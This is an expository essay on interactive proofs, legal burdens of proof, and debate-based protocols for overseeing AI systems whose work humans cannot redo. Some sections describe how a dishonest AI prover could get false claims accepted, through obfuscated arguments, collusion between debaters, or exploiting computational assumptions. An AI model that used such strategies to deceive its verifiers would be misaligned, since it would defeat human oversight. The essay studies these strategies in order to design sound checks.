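# Soundness, Completeness and the Burden of Proof in Interactive Proofs and Prover-Verifier Training

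## False acceptance, false rejection and the burden of proof

In an interactive proof, a weak but trusted party checks a claim from a stronger party it has no reason to trust. Theorists of computation have studied such procedures since the 1980s. AI researchers have since adopted the design because people increasingly have to decide whether to rely on an AI system's work that they could not have done themselves. Courts have long had rules for a decision that looks similar. Under these rules, called the burden of proof, one side must prove its case and loses if it does not.

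Suppose an AI system has written a program of many thousands of lines and claims that the program meets its specification. A reviewer has to accept or reject this claim. The reviewer is a competent engineer, but could not have written the program and does not have the weeks needed to read it line by line. The claim is true or false before the review begins, and the reviewer controls only the verdict, so there are four possible outcomes.

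| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The program meets its specification** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **The program does not meet it** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

A false acceptance puts a faulty program into use, while a false rejection wastes a good one, so somebody has to redo the work or go without it. Which error is worse depends on the program, because a bug in an insulin pump's software can kill someone, while a bug in a film recommender is a nuisance.

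*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who questions a language model about a claim. In this model, a rejection means that the review ends without acceptance, not that the claim has been found false. Similarly, Ross explains in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that a criminal court returns "not guilty" whenever the evidence falls short of what a conviction requires, even if the judge thinks there is a good chance that the accused did it.

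It is hard for a reviewer to keep both false acceptances and false rejections rare while knowing less than the party making the claim. Avoiding only one of these errors is easy, because a reviewer can reject every program to avoid accepting a faulty one, or accept every program to avoid rejecting a good one, without reading any of them.

### Prover and verifier

In the terms of interactive proofs, the AI system is the prover, the stronger but untrusted party that tries to get a claim accepted. The reviewer is the verifier, the weaker but trusted party that accepts or rejects the claim. They exchange messages under a protocol, which fixes in advance who sends what and when the verifier accepts. A prover is called honest if it follows the protocol, whatever its character or motives.

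A good protocol is both sound and complete. Soundness limits the probability of false acceptance for every prover in a stated class. Completeness guarantees that an honest prover gets a true claim accepted with high probability, so it covers only a prover who cooperates and is able to do the job. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines completeness as the existence of some sufficiently powerful prover who can get the verifier to accept every true claim. Its soundness condition is that no prover can get a false claim accepted with high probability.

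A guarantee can cover every prover, including those using strategies nobody has thought of, as a small example from Zhang and colleagues shows. An AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists all the requirements (this speaker is free at ten, those two sessions do not share a room), draws one at random, asks the AI system for the relevant records, and compares the answer with the originals. If the schedule violates one requirement out of a hundred, the organiser has a one in a hundred chance of drawing it. Nothing the AI system writes can lower that chance, because it controls neither the draw nor the original records, so the organiser does not need to guess what it will try. One draw gives poor protection, and the organiser needs many before passing them means much.

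The stated class of provers matters. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) construct some protocols that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power, and others that are sound only against provers that must finish computing in a feasible time.

Now suppose that the schedule has no conflicts, but the AI system cites the wrong record for one session. The check fails and the organiser rejects a true claim. The protocol is still working as specified, because completeness applies only when the prover follows it. After a rejection, the organiser does not know whether the schedule has a conflict or the prover made a mistake, could not find the right record, or withheld it.

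No protocol can protect both true and false claims from being misjudged, whatever the prover does, unless the verifier doesn't need a prover. A prover can always send nothing useful. The verifier would then have to accept true claims while rejecting false claims that arrive with the same useless messages, which it could do only if it could tell them apart alone. The asymmetry therefore exists whenever the verifier depends on the prover's help.

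This asymmetry concerns whom each promise covers, not which error is more likely or more serious. Shu and colleagues built a benchmark, Merlin-Bench, in which AI agents play the prover. Its protocols accept a false claim with a probability of at most about one in eight million, and reject an honest prover's true claim with a probability of at most one in ten billion. The limit on false rejection is much stricter, but it protects only honest provers.

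### Defaults, burdens and standards

Like a judge, the reviewer of the program cannot end with "maybe". Legal systems handle this with rules that, according to Linna and Linna (2025) in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, determine which party bears the consequences of an unproven fact. These rules are usually called the burden of proof, but the term is ambiguous. The Merriam-Webster's law dictionary entry in FindLaw's *Burden Of Proof* notes that the phrase covers two different burdens, and that people often use it for just one of them and sometimes for the standard of proof instead. Four things are worth separating.

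The default is the verdict given when nobody has presented enough evidence. If the prosecution at a theft trial offers no evidence, the court acquits.

The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for an issue to be considered. For example, a murder defendant who claims self-defence must present some evidence of it before the court will consider the claim.

The burden of persuasion determines which party loses if the decision-maker remains unconvinced. For example, if a plaintiff claims that the defendant accepted his offer, and the judge still cannot tell whether this is true after hearing all the evidence, the plaintiff loses.

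The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be before the party with the burden of proof wins. A prosecutor must prove theft beyond reasonable doubt, while a worker who sues an employer over missing safety equipment need only show that the employer more likely than not failed in its duty to provide it.

*Burdens of proof and presumptions* (Prakken and Sartor, 2018) distinguishes the two burdens by who loses on an issue. The burden of production is on the party that loses if nobody provides any evidence for the issue, and the burden of persuasion is on the party that loses if the evidence is balanced.

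The answers can differ, as *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (2009), an earlier work by the same two scholars, shows with two cases. A woman sued over a contract claims that she was insane when she agreed to it, and a man on trial for murder claims that he acted in self-defence. Each must produce some evidence for the claim, or the court will ignore it. If both do, and the evidence on each claim is evenly balanced, the woman loses on the point because she had to persuade the court that she was insane. The man goes free because the prosecution had to persuade the court that he did *not* act in self-defence.

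The standard of proof can also change without changing who bears the burden. Ross points out that civil courts sometimes hold people liable for sexual assault after criminal courts have acquitted them of it. The accusing side has to persuade the court in both cases, but a civil court can find against the defendant with more doubt remaining.

Whoever sets the rules for the program review makes the same choices, knowingly or not. An interactive proof normally puts the whole burden on the prover. The AI system has to supply the argument, and the claim fails if the verifier is not satisfied. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, the verdict defaults to "reject" once the person reaches their limit on questions. A company in a hurry might instead deploy every program unless the reviewer finds a fault in it, so that the AI system wins whenever the reviewer runs out of time. A mixed rule could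 require the reviewer to first point to a part of the program that looks wrong, after which the AI system must prove that part correct or lose. Self-defence works in roughly this way, with the reviewer in the position of the accused.

Under any of these rules, somebody must still decide how much checking is enough, and reducing one of the two errors increases the other. Ross notes that in criminal law, a more demanding standard of proof leads to fewer convictions of innocent people but more acquittals of guilty ones. Zhang and colleagues find a similar tradeoff in their reviews, where both people and AI systems sometimes make mistakes. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but also adds a chance that a true claim will be wrongly rejected.

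### Checking what one could not have found

Overseers of AI systems are interested in provers and verifiers because they can't simply redo the work themselves, and checking an argument is often far easier than finding it. For example, proving that a program with loops is correct usually requires finding loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. Finding them can take insight, but once they are written down, a tool can check them mechanically. Shu and colleagues describe AI agents that now find the invariants, while tools such as Dafny check them.

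On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's AI model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and came with no human-readable paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement of "full confidence" in the result. Their checks matched four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted beforehand. Buzzard asked if the statement written in Lean really expresses the Riemann hypothesis, if the code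 compiles, if the theorem it proves is the one it states, and if the proof takes advantage of a bug in Lean's core. A checker can answer all four without trusting Claude or understanding the proof.

Torres also mentions Alessandro Masullo's human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. The hypothesis is true, so any real gap in the draft is a fault in the argument, not the claim. A verifier who had only the draft might well have rejected a true statement, and would have been right to do so.

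Most work that AI systems do cannot be checked by a formal proof checker such as Lean. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, where only human judgement can settle whether each passage is right, and paying a person to read the whole document for one training label would cost far too much. The verifier may also be another AI model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of language models as provers and verifiers, warns that a model working near the limit of its competence can both raise spurious objections to sound arguments and miss the flaws in bad ones.

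A procedure that limits false acceptance against every prover, but protects true claims only when the prover cooperates, resembles a legal burden of proof because in both, one party must make the case and loses if it fails. But the burden of persuasion only determines who loses when jurors are in doubt, so a court can place it on the prosecution and still convict many innocent people if its jurors are easy to convince. Soundness gives overseers a limit on how often the verifier accepts false claims, including those it would accept confidently.

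## What is proved about a single prover

The definition behind this limit comes from *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985), which compares a proof written in a book with a proof explained in class. Explaining a proof in class is much easier, because a lecturer only has to answer the questions that students ask, while the author of a book has to answer every possible question in advance. The definition is meant to capture proofs of the classroom kind. László Babai published a similar definition in the same year, with a prover named Merlin and a verifier named Arthur.

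### The definition

In both versions, the verifier can toss coins and has to finish in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the length of the claim. The prover can take as long as it likes. A verifier's procedure is an interactive proof for a type of claim if it meets two conditions, where c and s are probabilities and c is larger than s:

- Completeness: there is a prover that, for every true claim, gets the verifier to accept with probability at least c.
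- Soundness: for every false claim, every prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at most s.

Common values are 2/3 for c and 1/3 for s. A designer can prove completeness by describing one prover strategy and showing that it succeeds. Proving soundness requires showing that no strategy succeeds, usually by pointing to something the prover cannot know or predict.

The probabilities come only from the verifier's own coins. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff point out that the verifier does not need to trust the prover, or even know what it is, as long as it can trust those coins. The probability bounds also hold for each claim individually, rather than on average over claims. Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, contrasts this guarantee with the usual way of testing an AI model. A model that answers 99% of test questions correctly can still be wrong on the question a user cares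 about, and the user cannot tell from the test score whether it is. If the model also has to convince a sound verifier of each answer, the verifier accepts any particular wrong answer with probability at most s.

The soundness error s is the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, which differs from the chance that an accepted claim is false. If a prover submits a thousand false claims and s is one third, the verifier may accept more than three hundred of them. So s has to be small before acceptance is strong evidence that a claim is true, and repeating the protocol can make it small.

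### Two graphs and a secret coin

The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points, some of which are joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the relabelling, which the verifier checks line by line. Showing that they are *not* isomorphic looks much harder. Two graphs with 50 points have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible relabellings, and we learn little about the rest by showing that one fails. Nobody knows a type of short written proof that works for every non-isomorphic pair.

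Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, found an interactive one. Suppose one graph is a path of four points in a row, the other is a star with one point in the centre joined to three others, and the prover claims that they are not isomorphic. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to pick either the path or the star.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
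3. The prover says which graph it came from, and the verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

An honest prover always passes. In this example it only has to look for a point with three lines, which the star has and the path does not. For large graphs it may need a lot of computation, but the definition allows that.

Now suppose the claim is false, because both graphs are paths with different labels. Every shuffled path is equally likely to have come from either graph, so the message contains no information about the coin. The prover can only guess, and is right half the time however much computing power it has. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, compares the protocol to a blind tasting, in which Athena claims that nectar from two kinds of jar tastes different and has to identify the source of each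 of a hundred glasses.

The protocol fails if the prover can see the coin, because it could then answer correctly whether or not the graphs differ. Surprisingly, secret coins are not needed in general. In Babai's version, Merlin sees each of Arthur's coins as soon as it lands, but not the coins still to come. Goldwasser and Sipser later showed that any claim with an interactive proof also has one with public coins, though the protocol may be quite different. Goldreich takes this to mean that asking random questions is as powerful as asking clever ones.

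Repetition is simple in the graph protocol because an honest prover passes each round with certainty, so extra rounds take more time but never cause a true claim to be rejected. When an honest prover sometimes fails, the verifier should accept if a majority of rounds pass, rather than require every round to pass. If true claims pass a round two thirds of the time and the verifier demands 20 passes out of 20, it will accept a true claim only about once in 3,300 attempts. Over 101 rounds with fresh coins, an honest prover with a true claim passes about 67 on average, while a prover with a false claim passes at most about 34 on average. A majority rule then errs less than once in a thousand times in either direction. False acceptance and false rejection therefore trade off against each other for a fixed amount of checking, but more rounds can reduce both, provided that true claims are more likely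 than false ones to pass each round.

### Removing one error entirely

Repetition makes both errors tiny but brings neither to zero. Furer, Goldreich and colleagues (1989) showed in *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems* that a protocol can remove false rejection entirely, because any claim with an interactive proof also has one in which an honest prover never fails. They also showed that a protocol can remove false acceptance entirely only for claims that do not need interaction.

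Removing false rejection starts with a public-coin protocol, repeated until the errors are small. Suppose the verifier then tosses 100 coins in the whole conversation, and each error has a probability of at most one in a thousand. If the claim is true, an honest prover succeeds on at least 99.9% of the possible coin sequences, and the remaining sequences cause the false rejections.

The new protocol adds one message at the start, in which the prover sends the verifier 100 masks, each a string of 100 zeros and ones. The verifier then tosses its 100 coins as before, but the two parties play 100 copies of the original protocol side by side. Each copy uses the same coins, except that the coins at positions where that copy's mask has a one are turned over. The verifier accepts if it would have accepted in at least one copy.

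When the claim is true, the prover fails only if the coins are unlucky in all 100 copies. If the masks are chosen at random, the chance of this is at most one in 10³⁰⁰ for any given sequence of coins. There are only about 10³⁰⁰ sequences, so almost every choice of masks lets the prover succeed on all of them. A prover with unlimited computing power can find such masks and send them, so the verifier never rejects a true claim.

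A prover with a false claim also gets to choose the masks, but this helps it very little. Flipping fixed positions in a random sequence leaves it random, so each copy still accepts with probability at most one in a thousand, and the chance that any of the 100 copies accepts is at most one in ten. Repeating the new protocol lowers this chance further. Furer and colleagues showed that a prover that coordinates its answers across copies gains nothing in any single copy, because a prover in the original protocol could imitate it by simulating the other 99.

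Suppose a verifier never accepts a false claim, whatever its coin tosses and whatever the prover does. Then a record of one conversation that ended in acceptance, together with the verifier's coin tosses, is a written proof of the claim. Anyone can check that the verifier's messages follow from those tosses and that the conversation leads to acceptance, and no such record exists for a false claim. The claim therefore belongs to NP, the class of claims with short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time without tossing coins or asking questions.

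A record of the graph protocol does not by itself prove the claim to someone who reads it later. The record might state that the coin chose the first graph, that the verifier sent a certain shuffled version, and that the prover answered "the first". A lucky guess about two isomorphic graphs produces the same kind of record. Only the verifier has reason to be convinced, because only the verifier knows that it tossed the coin fairly and kept the result secret. A later reader has to trust the verifier on both points.

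Most complexity theorists believe that interactive proofs reach far beyond NP. If so, using them for problems outside NP means allowing some chance of false acceptance, though 20 rounds are enough to reduce it to 2⁻²⁰. Furer and colleagues point out that a protocol in which an honest prover never fails keeps that property even if a bad random number generator makes the verifier's coins biased or predictable. However, its limit on false acceptance may no longer hold.

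### What a rejection means

If the verifier rejects the claim that two graphs are not isomorphic, either the claim is false or the prover did not follow the protocol, because an honest prover with a true claim would have passed. The verifier cannot tell which of the two happened.

The definition does not require the prover to show that a false claim is false. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff emphasize "yes-instances", the claims that are true. They want a way to show that a true claim is true, and if the claim is false, they write, "we do not care".

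An overseer often needs to know whether a claim is false, and that requires a separate proof of the opposite claim. For graph non-isomorphism this is easy, because a prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the relabelling that turns one into the other. If the verifier offers to check either proof, the prover may establish that the graphs are different, that they are the same, or neither. In the last case the verifier has learned nothing about the graphs from the protocol. It might still draw a conclusion from the prover's failure if it knew that the prover was capable and wanted to succeed, but then it would be relying on the prover's abilities and motives, which the protocol was designed to make irrelevant.

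Some claims have opposites that are harder to prove. Consider a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. A prover can show that some assignment makes the formula true by sending that assignment, but to show that none does, it has to rule out every assignment, and with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰. Researchers widely believe that some of these negative claims have no short written proof.

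### Proving either side

Interactive proofs can handle these claims too. In 1990 Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of claims that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer that can decide a claim can also decide its opposite by reversing the answer, so whenever a claim has an interactive proof, its opposite has one too.

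The main idea of the proof is to turn logic into arithmetic. Suppose a prover claims that no assignment makes the formula "x or y, and not x" true. The claim is false, because setting x to false and y to true makes the formula true. We write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "or" with addition, "and" with multiplication, and "not x" with 1 − x. The formula becomes (x + y)(1 − x), which is zero for assignments that make the formula false and positive for those that make it true. The prover is now claiming that the four values of this expression add up to 0, but they add up to 1.

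From here on, both parties work with remainders after division by a prime number, say 101. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a polynomial in x, and checks that the values of the polynomial it receives at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total. The correct polynomial is (2x + 1)(1 − x), whose values add up to 1. Sending it would expose the prover, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as the constant 0.

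The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 100 and substitutes it for x. Two different polynomials of degree two can agree at no more than two points, and these two agree only at 1 and 50. If the verifier picks 7, the prover has to defend the claim that the sum over y at x = 7 is 0, when it is really 11. The parties repeat the step for y. Both variables are now numbers, so the verifier can calculate the expression itself and catch the lie. In each step, at most two of the 101 possible numbers let the prover escape, so its total chance of escaping is below 4%. A large enough prime makes this chance as small as needed.

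With 100 variables, the verifier needs only 100 such steps. At each step, a prover that started with a false claim must defend another false claim about a simpler expression, unless it gets lucky. The proof covers all of PSPACE by extending the method to formulas that mix "for every" with "there exists", using products for "for every" and sums for "there exists".

According to Paradise, the theorem means that an efficient verifier can check any problem "you could dream of solving" with the help of an untrusted prover. The verifier's work is efficient, but the honest prover may have to do an enormous amount of computation. In the protocol above, its obvious strategy is to sum the expression over every assignment, which means about 10³⁰ terms for 100 variables. Goldreich shows that polynomial memory is always enough to play the best possible strategy against a given verifier, but this can still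 take exponential time. Completeness may therefore require a prover that nobody could ever run. The verifier also needs a formula that it can evaluate at the end, and the method fails, as Chen and colleagues note, when the computation has to query something like human judgement.

### Provers with limited computing power

Any real prover, including an AI system, has limited computing power. Goldreich distinguishes two ways a designer can use this fact. The designer can require the *honest* prover to be efficient, which makes the result stronger because true claims can then be proved in practice and false ones are no easier to get accepted. The designer can also assume that a *cheating* prover is limited, but this makes the result weaker because the verifier is protected only if the assumption holds.

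In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum gave a stronger kind of proof, now called doubly efficient. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier does far less work than repeating the computation would take. The prover claims that a computation gave a certain output, and the parties treat the computation as a circuit arranged in layers. Using the same polynomial method, they reduce the claim about the output to a claim about the layer below, and continue down to a claim about the input, which the verifier can check alone. The verifier saves the most work when the circuit is large and regular but has few layers, as it does when much of the computation can run in parallel. Soundness is still statistical, so it holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

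Computational soundness covers only provers limited to a feasible amount of computation. Goldreich explains that protocols which place this limit on both honest and cheating provers are called arguments, to distinguish them from proofs. In a well-known construction by Kilian, which Micali developed further, the prover writes out a long proof in a redundant format, in which an error anywhere shows up in many places. The prover then uses a hash function to compress the proof into a short digest and sends the verifier only the digest. The verifier asks to see a few places in the proof, chosen at random, and the prover reveals them with evidence that they match the digest.

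There are more files than digests, so some different files must share a digest. A prover that could find such files could decide what its "proof" had contained after learning which places the verifier will check. The protocol is sound only as long as this search is infeasible. Relying on this assumption lets the verifier read much less, and computational soundness can also reduce the number of messages. For one kind of computation, Chen and colleagues have a statistically sound protocol in which the number of messages grows with the depth of the circuit, and a computationally sound one in which it stays constant.

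Repetition is also less reliable when soundness is only computational. Running a protocol several times in sequence reduces the chance of false acceptance, but Goldreich warns that running the copies in parallel does not always do so. The larger concern for overseers is that a more capable AI system might find an attack the designers thought infeasible. Statistical soundness avoids this problem because it holds even against provers with unlimited computing power.

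Assumptions about what is infeasible are sometimes wrong. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic soon published another refutation. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies a formula made of clauses with three variables each. If it were true, every algorithm for n variables would need time that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm's exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

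The refutation does not affect the graph protocol, the 1989 result, IP = PSPACE or the proofs of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, because none of them depends on any problem being hard. They would be much less interesting if P equalled NP, since a verifier could then find short proofs itself. That question was still open as of Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 3, 2026).

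Arguments based on hash functions usually assume only that no polynomial-time attack exists, and the new algorithm is far slower than polynomial. It also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, where translating an instance into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. The same can happen with a hash function. Designers can no longer assume that breaking a function with a very small circuit takes fully exponential time, at least for large enough inputs. Such inputs would be too large for any computer to store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm behind its main theorem tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

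## What is proved about two opposing provers

The protocol behind IP = PSPACE needs a formula that the verifier can evaluate. Suppose the claim is that a competent lawyer would find every clause of a contract clear. A lawyer can read a clause and answer yes or no, but nobody can write down the formula behind the answer.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Theorists model this situation with an oracle, a source of answers that anyone can query but nobody can look inside. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives both the prover and the verifier access to it. A prover's query represents an AI system predicting what people would say, which takes little effort, while a verifier's query represents asking a person. The number of verifier queries therefore measures how much human work a protocol needs.

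The polynomial method fails here because the verifier can no longer substitute a number such as 7 for true or false. A lawyer, for example, can judge any written clause, but no clause has a 7 in place of true or false. The problem is not limited to this method, because IP = PSPACE itself is no longer true in general once computations can query an oracle. The PCP theorem, which lets a verifier check a specially encoded proof by reading three randomly chosen bits, fails too.

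Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved a worst-case limit on how much a single prover can help a verifier. Their result uses a random oracle, which gives a random but fixed answer to each query. For any number of steps t, some claims can be decided in t steps with access to the oracle, but no verifier can check all of them with a number of oracle queries that grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the verifier can interact with the prover and a cheating prover is assumed to have limited computing power.

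For example, suppose the contract has 10,000 clauses, only one of them is unclear, and the verifier can't guess which. The prover behaves exactly as it would if that clause were clear, so nothing it sends will point to the problem. A verifier that asks lawyers about 100 clauses will miss the unclear one 99% of the time.

### Adding an opponent

A second AI system with the opposite interest could point out a flaw in the first system's argument. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The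 judge hears only one line of argument, not every consideration that bears on the choice.

Complexity theorists call both debaters provers. To distinguish them, we call the one arguing for a claim the prover and the one arguing against it the critic.

Suppose the prover claims that there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are 172. It has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 173. The true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of the prover's counts is wrong, and the critic points to a wrong one. The prover then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds only one number is left, so the judge only has to check the prover's addition and test whether that number is prime.

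The same procedure can count the clear clauses in a contract, with one question to a lawyer at the end. Every question it puts to the oracle is one a lawyer could answer, so it still works where the single-prover method fails. More generally, Irving and colleagues showed that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge when both sides play optimally, and this still holds when an oracle is added.

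The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting example, the critic has to know which half contains the error, and for large numbers the best known way of counting primes takes exponential time. Whether debate works in practice therefore depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary between settings.

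### A definition with two honest parties

The 2023 paper replaced unlimited debaters with ones that could exist. Its definition has a prover A, a critic B and a verifier V, and two probabilities, c above one half and s below it:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and A is honest, V accepts with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- Soundness: if the claim is false and B is honest, V accepts with probability at most s, whatever A does.

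With two opposing parties, completeness and soundness have the same form, which they do not with a single prover. Each holds as long as one party follows the protocol, whatever the other does. Completeness therefore protects an honest prover with a true claim even from a critic that raises false objections, as trained critics sometimes do.

But soundness now depends on someone other than the verifier. In the graph protocol, the verifier's secret coin was enough to catch a false claim. Here a false claim may well get through if the critic is incompetent or if the two AI systems cooperate. The definition gives no guarantee when neither party is honest.

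The protocols are doubly efficient for both honest parties. An honest party needs only enough power to carry out the computation in dispute, with a modest overhead, even if its dishonest opponent has unlimited computing power.

### One writes out everything, the other names one step

The two parties still have very different jobs. In the simplest protocol, the prover writes out the whole computation, including every human judgement it relies on. The critic names one step it says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. For the contract, the prover would state that each of the 10,000 clauses is clear, the critic would name clause 6,218, and a lawyer would read only that clause.

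Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits the judge has to read. Suppose the computation is a circuit with a million gates, each combining two bits into one. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate the critic has named, and three more for the gate's two inputs and its output. They proved that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits. This counts only the bits read, and a single disputed step can still be hard for the person who has to judge it.

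The prover must first produce a complete argument, which is something like a burden of production for the whole case. The critic must then object to a specific step before anyone checks that step. If the critic names no step, the prover's answer stands. In a single-prover proof, the default goes against the prover, which loses if it stays silent.

During training, a false objection doesn't harm an honest prover if judgements are consistent, because the verifier checks the step and finds it correct. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the same debate without human judgements and trust the prover's output unless the critic objects. The critic could then block a good answer by objecting falsely, or let a bad one through by missing a flaw. Whether to keep this default in deployment is a separate decision from how to train the models.

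### When people disagree

Human judgement is less consistent than this. If three quarters of reviewers think a study is flawed, there is no single correct answer for the prover to write down. The main protocol in the 2023 paper handles this with an oracle that answers "yes" to each question with a fixed probability.

The paper's example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan: search the literature, exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. The prover carries out the plan while the critic watches. When they reach the question of whether a particular study is clearly flawed, the protocol works as follows:

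1. The prover states the probability that a human would call the study flawed, say 3/4.
2. The prover and the critic each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43. Neither can bias the result if the other's number is random.
3. If the result is at most 3/4, the study counts as flawed and the prover excludes it. Otherwise the study stays in.
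4. The critic can stop the debate if it thinks that 3/4 is wrong. Human raters then answer the question many times. The prover wins if the share who say "flawed" is close enough to 3/4, and loses otherwise.

If the critic never stops the debate, the verifier accepts whatever answer the plan produces.

Small errors in the stated probabilities can add up. Suppose a plan gives a positive answer only if a hundred separate judgements all come out "yes". The answer is always positive if each "yes" is certain, but only about 37% of the time if each has a 99% chance. The theorem therefore assumes a Lipschitz condition with constant K, which means that if no judgement's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. For the plan with a hundred judgements, K is about 100.

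The number of human answers the verifier needs grows with K² but not with the length of the computation. This is a strong result for very long computations, but the numbers are large. With the constants printed in the paper, the prover's probability must be accurate to within about a sixth of a percentage point even when K is 1, and checking this takes about 20 million human answers to the one disputed question. The team's Lean formalization has different constants. The theorem is about how the number of answers grows, so these figures should not be read as practical estimates.

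The proof assumes that the original plan, carried out in full by honest people, gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time. The debate's guarantee is slightly weaker, because the prover's probabilities can be slightly wrong without the verifier noticing. If the prover is honest, the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5, and if the critic is honest, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2/5. A single debate is therefore weak evidence, but a majority vote over 101 independent debates errs at most about 2% of the time, and a majority vote over 501 errs less than once in 100,000 times.

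The researcher does not have to supply the plan, because the prover can propose one and justify it. The critic can then attack both the justification and the execution. Everything the prover relies on still has to appear in a written argument that people could check in full if they had unlimited patience. Both AI systems also have to predict human judgements accurately.

### Flaws that nobody can find

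The more ambitious 2018 game has debaters focus on one part of an argument and never write out the rest, so the full argument can be far too long for anyone to write. This works only if the critic knows which part to focus on.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains the difficulty with an example from Beth Barnes. A dishonest prover claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The prover splits the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic knows from the test that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which. If the critic guesses, the prover splits the chosen interval into ten more.

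Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after people debating physics questions in experiments had produced such arguments. The prover does not need to know where the flaw is either, because it only has to build an argument in which the flaw could be anywhere.

Letting the critic win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere would not fix this, because a dishonest critic can say the same about any long argument, including a correct one. The flawed argument and the correct one would look much the same to the judge, since both are complicated and every step that anyone checks turns out to be fine. If the critic has to find the flaw, the judge will accept some false claims, and if the prover has to show that there isn't one, the judge will reject some true ones.

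### Moving the burden to the prover

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced a protocol that implements the second choice in a controlled way. The critic becomes an estimator, which only has to give the probability that each part of the argument is true and never has to find a flaw. The prover has to show that these probabilities are wrong.

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
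2. The prover breaks the question into a few subclaims, and says whether the estimator's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A random draw from these probabilities produces a set of answers to the subclaims, which together imply an answer to the question above them. The prover gains if this moves in the direction it predicted and loses if it moves the other way.
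5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with higher stakes. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches one drawn at random using the estimator's first probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

In the factoring example, the estimator can assign each of the ten subclaims a probability of 90%, on the basis that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Suppose the prover picks a subclaim and answers that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 10 points. Otherwise it loses 90, so its average gain is zero. The average is also zero if it answers "too high". To gain points on average, the prover would have to find where the factor is.

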